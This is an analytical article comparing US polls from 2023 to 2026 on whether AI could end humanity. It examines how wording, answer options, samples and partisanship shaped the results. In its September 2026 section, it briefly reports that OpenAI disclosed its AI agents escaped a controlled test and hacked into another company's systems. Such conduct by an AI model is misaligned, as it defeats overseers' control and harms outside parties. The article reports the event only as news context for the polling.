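Researchers did cite the polls. AI Impacts counted both among 45 surveys it considered high-quality. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) also lists both in its references. Its literature review mentions public concern about "existential threats" without giving a percentage or the wording of any question. This accurately describes Monmouth's poll, which asked about worry, but fits the Reuters/Ipsos statement less well because that statement was about possibility.

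## How the answer varied with the question and the year, March 2023 to late 2026

Several other pollsters asked Americans about AI and human survival in the spring of 2023. Their results differ from one another, and from Monmouth's 55% and Reuters/Ipsos's 61%, by far more than opinion could have changed in a few months.

### Different questions in the same spring

In March the London polling company Public First asked 2,052 adults about seven potential dangers over the next 50 years. AI Impacts records that 56% were worried about AI, almost the same share as in Monmouth's poll, and that AI ranked sixth. Only half as many, 28%, thought there was a real risk of AI leading to a breakdown in human civilisation, which placed it last.

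YouGov asked 20,810 adults in early April how concerned they were that AI might "cause the end of the human race on Earth", and 46% were concerned (19% very, 27% somewhat). Respondents had just read a question about pausing AI development that quoted fears of "profound risks to society and humanity". After feedback from social media and the press, YouGov ran a second poll of 1,000 adult citizens a few days later. It began by asking about human extinction in general, moved the pause question later, and listed AI alongside eight other possible causes. It also let people answer that extinction from AI was impossible, and 10% did. The share concerned about AI was again 46%.

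Monmouth's worry question also came after several others about AI's possible harms. YouGov's results suggest the order may not have mattered much, although YouGov changed so many things at once that some effects could have cancelled each other out.

In the second poll, more people were concerned about nuclear weapons (66%), world war (66%), a pandemic (53%) and climate change (52%) ending the human race than about AI doing so (46%). AI came lower still on likelihood, with 44% thinking it at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity. Only an inability to have children and an alien invasion scored lower.

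YouGov had first asked about the end of the human race without naming a cause, and only 43% were concerned. Anyone concerned about nuclear weapons ending humanity should also be concerned about humanity ending, so at least 23% of respondents gave inconsistent answers. According to YouGov, mentioning a specific cause makes people more likely to express concern. Monmouth and Ipsos both named AI in their questions, so the same effect could have raised their figures.

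Older adults were more worried than younger ones in Monmouth's poll but less worried in YouGov's second poll, where 60% of adults under 30 were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 30% of those aged 65 and over. Rethink Priorities also found that older people were less inclined to think extinction from AI at all likely. Monmouth's age gap was barely larger than chance might produce, so it is weak evidence against the two online polls. But careless answers may have exaggerated the age gap in the online polls. A quarter of YouGov's respondents were concerned about an alien invasion ending the human race, and the age gap on that question was about as large as on AI.

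In the same YouGov poll, 63% of people who often used AI tools were concerned, compared with 37% of those who never did. If people feared AI because they were unfamiliar with it, we would expect the reverse, though frequent users were presumably younger.

Rethink Priorities thought YouGov's question was ambiguous because "concerned" could describe how probable people thought extinction was, how bad it would be, or how anxious they felt. Its own April survey asked about likelihood separately and set time limits. It estimated that 9% of adults thought extinction from AI at least "moderately likely" within 10 years, and 22% within 50. The YouGov question that produced the 44% figure had no time limit, so respondents could count the very distant future. When Rethink Priorities asked people to pick the single most likely cause of human extinction, an estimated 4% chose AI and 42% chose nuclear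 war.

In June it ran another survey, which asked for a probability of extinction by 2100.

| Pollster, 2023 | Question (shortened) | Answer format | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public First, March | Could AI lead to a breakdown in human civilisation? | Judged with six other dangers | 2,052 adults, online | 28% see a real risk |
| Public First, March | Risk that advanced AI causes extinction within 100 years | Choice of six options | Same | Median 1% |
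| YouGov, early April | Concern that AI will end the human race | Degrees of concern | 20,810 adults, online | 46% concerned |
| YouGov, 7–11 April | Same | Same, skipped by those who answered "impossible" | 1,000 adult citizens, opt-in | 46% concerned |
| YouGov, 7–11 April | Likelihood of AI ending the human race | Degrees of likelihood, no time limit | Same | 44% at least somewhat likely |
| Rethink Priorities, April | Likelihood of extinction from AI within 10 and 50 years | Degrees of likelihood | 2,444 adults, opt-in | 9% and 22% at least moderately likely |
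| Rethink Priorities, April | Most likely cause of human extinction | Pick one | Same | 4% AI |
| Rethink Priorities, June | Probability of extinction from AI by 2100 | A probability | 2,407 adults, online | Median 15% |

### How the median can be both 1% and 15%

A median is the middle answer when all the answers are ranked from lowest to highest, so it depends on which figures respondents can choose.

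Public First offered six options, and 1% was the third-lowest. An answer of 1% looks moderate on a list such as 0%, 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 50% (an invented example), but it is almost the lowest possible answer on a scale from 0 to 100. Someone who thinks extinction unlikely but not absurd, and who has never put a number on it, might choose 1% from the list but say 10% on the scale. AI Impacts lists no set options for Rethink Priorities' question, so people could presumably give any percentage. Those with no idea may also have said 50%, much as GovAI's respondents in 2018 seemed to default to the middle of the scale.

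The other differences between the surveys explain less. Public First asked about the next hundred years and Rethink Priorities about the 77 years to 2100, which should have made Rethink Priorities' figure slightly lower. News about AI and extinction increased between March and June, but on Rethink Priorities' question about daily worry, the share who worried at least "a fair amount" rose only from 29% in April to 32% in June. The June survey also asked about the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction, which could have raised people's estimates if they read it first.

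Among those who chose less than 1%, the most common reason, given by 53%, was that something else, such as climate change or nuclear war, was more likely to destroy civilisation. Some people were evidently comparing risks, although Public First had asked for a probability. Both medians correctly summarise the answers, but neither is a reliable estimate of how likely Americans thought extinction was.

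### Questions that pollsters repeated

Monmouth can no longer update its figure because the university closed its polling institute on 1 July 2025. President Patrick Leahy wrote in *Important Update on the Monmouth University Polling Institute* that public polling no longer fitted the university's strategic goals and that polling had become more difficult and more expensive.

Reuters and Ipsos did return to their questions. In August 2025, Ipsos (2025) put three of the 2023 statements to 4,446 adults.

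| Statement (shortened) | Agree, May 2023 | Agree, August 2025 | Disagree, May 2023 | Disagree, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI will have unpredictable consequences that people can't control | 67% | 67% | 18% | 14% |
| AI's uncontrollable effects could be so harmful that they may risk humankind's future | 61% | 58% | 22% | 20% |
| AI is bad for humanity | 52% | 47% | 29% | 31% |

The 2023 respondents were volunteers, whereas those in 2025 came from Ipsos's KnowledgePanel, a probability sample. The 3-point fall on humankind's future may therefore reflect the change of sample. Even if both samples had been random, the fall would barely exceed the margin of error on the difference, about 2.7 points.

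The balance of opinion on that statement hardly moved. Both agreement and disagreement fell because more people answered "don't know" or skipped the question. Among those who gave an opinion, 74% agreed in 2025, compared with 73% in 2023. The share calling AI bad for humanity fell more, and disagreement with that view rose, so this change is more likely to reflect a real shift in opinion, though it could also come from the new sample.

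The repeat got less attention than the original. Ipsos' *Most Americans support government regulation of AI* (2025) reported the 67% who expected uncontrollable consequences but left out the 58%.

In 2023, Republicans were 8 points more likely than Democrats to agree about the risk to humankind. In 2025, Democrats were more likely to agree, by 65% to 58%. This 7-point gap is nearly twice what chance would produce. A new sample might shift both parties' answers in the same direction, but it is less likely to have moved Democrats up by 6 points and Republicans down by 9.

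Ipsos (2026) surveyed 4,531 adults from the same panel in June 2026 and repeated the question about the increased use of AI. It found that 73% were concerned, up from 68% in May 2023, with the same change of sample in between. Concern rose from 69% to 80% among Democrats and fell from 75% to 71% among Republicans. The released questions do not include the statement about humankind's future, but Ipsos held some questions back for later publication.

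YouGov repeated a question more directly about human survival. *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* (September 2026) reports that the share of liberals concerned that AI would end humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives hardly changed (45%, then 44%). The 19-point rise is too large to put down to chance, since even with only 250 liberals in each poll, the margin of error on the difference would be about 9 points.

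The two sets of results are consistent, although liberals and conservatives are not the same groups as Democrats and Republicans. Republicans were more alarmed about AI under Joe Biden, and Democrats were more alarmed under Donald Trump, possibly because people are gloomier when the other party holds the presidency. The August 2025 poll showed a similar divide on the economy, with 91% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans concerned about a recession.

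Trump's own views may have contributed. He has dismissed warnings about existential risk and treated AI as an economic priority, according to Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). Either explanation might lead us to expect that conservatives became less concerned, but in YouGov's polls they did not. Perhaps news about AI raised concern on both sides while politics lowered it among conservatives, though none of these polls tested that.

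### The polls of September 2026

AI was prominent in the news in September 2026. OpenAI had disclosed that its AI agents escaped a controlled test and hacked into another company's systems, and a researcher had left Anthropic over fears of an existential threat. Public First ran a poll for Politico, and Anadolu Agency reported the results. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) covered a poll by *The Economist* and YouGov. Further results appeared in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) and Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

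| Poll, September 2026 | What respondents judged | Result | Comparable with 2023? |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | Concern about AI causing the end of humanity | 61% of liberals, 44% of conservatives | Yes, with YouGov's April polls |
| Quinnipiac | Concern that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival" | 38% very, 35% somewhat | Loosely, with Monmouth |
| Politico/Public First | Risk that advanced AI could eventually destroy humanity | 17% "almost certain", 20% "significant", 26% moderate | No: different options from March 2023 |
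| CBS News | Worry that AI models will "act on their own to harm people" | A majority worried | No: harm, not extinction |
| Economist/YouGov | Seriousness of AI's risks | "Very serious" for 53% of Democrats, 29% of Republicans | No: risks in general |
| Reuters/Ipsos | AI's impact on society | 39% negative, 11% positive | No: first asked in March 2026 |

Quinnipiac's 73% is 18 points higher than Monmouth's 55% on a similar question. Both polls asked about a possible threat to human survival and offered two levels of concern and two of unconcern. Quinnipiac found 38% "very" concerned, while Monmouth found 25% "very" worried. Some of the gap may come from the pollsters' different methods or from the wording, since people may say they are "concerned" more readily than "worried".

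Other results from 2023 show how much such details can matter. YouGov's figure in April was 46%, 9 points below Monmouth's in January. In July, YouGov's poll for the AI Policy Institute found 76% of voters at least somewhat concerned, slightly more than Quinnipiac found three years later. That question offered three levels of concern and only one of unconcern, which probably raised the total. Public concern may well have grown since 2023, but the 18-point difference does not measure by how much.

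Quinnipiac's May 2023 poll isn't directly comparable with its 2026 poll. In 2023, according to AI Impacts, 54% of respondents said AI posed a danger to humanity and 31% said it would benefit humanity. That question made people weigh danger against benefit, whereas in 2026 they could be concerned about human survival and still expect AI to do good.

Some of the 73% may also have been thinking of misuse. When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents harming humanity. A person who fears that terrorists will use AI to make a weapon could be "very concerned" about human survival without expecting AI to escape control.

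Public First, which conducted the Politico poll, also asked about AI in March 2023. Then, 28% saw a real risk to civilisation, while in 2026, 63% saw at least a moderate risk to humanity. The questions are too different to treat this as a 35-point rise. Someone who puts the chance of human extinction at 5% might reasonably call it a moderate risk, given the stakes, but hesitate to say that AI could bring about a breakdown in civilisation. Anadolu Agency also reports that 70% of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 saw at least a moderate risk, compared with 60% of Trump voters, a split consistent with the other recent polls.

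Reuters's "new high" comes from a much shorter series. In September, 39% said AI was having a negative impact on society, the highest share since Reuters/Ipsos began asking the question six months earlier. That was up from 36% in August, but the September poll of 1,277 adults had a margin of error of 3 points, so the increase could be chance.

Two polls from earlier in 2026 show that a later question can also produce a lower number. In one, at the start of the year, YouGov asked about concern that "a technology" would cause the end of the human race. 41% were concerned, compared with 46% who were concerned about AI in 2023, even though the broader question included AI. Not naming AI probably lowered the result, as it had in the 2023 question about extinction in general.

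The other poll dealt with likelihood. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, described a survey of 3,008 registered voters by the online magazine The Argument between 29 May and 3 June. In it, 27% said that humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI. In April 2023, 44% of YouGov's respondents had called this at least "somewhat likely". The two polls sampled different populations, and "somewhat likely" is a weaker statement than "likely", so the lower figure isn't evidence that fear had declined.

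Only 6% of The Argument's respondents named AI as one of their two most important issues, and 25% thought extinction likely but did not name AI. People in the second group may still care about AI, since it could rank third for them. The figures imply that only about 2% of respondents both thought extinction likely and named AI. That is roughly 7% of those who thought extinction likely, barely above the 6% among all voters.
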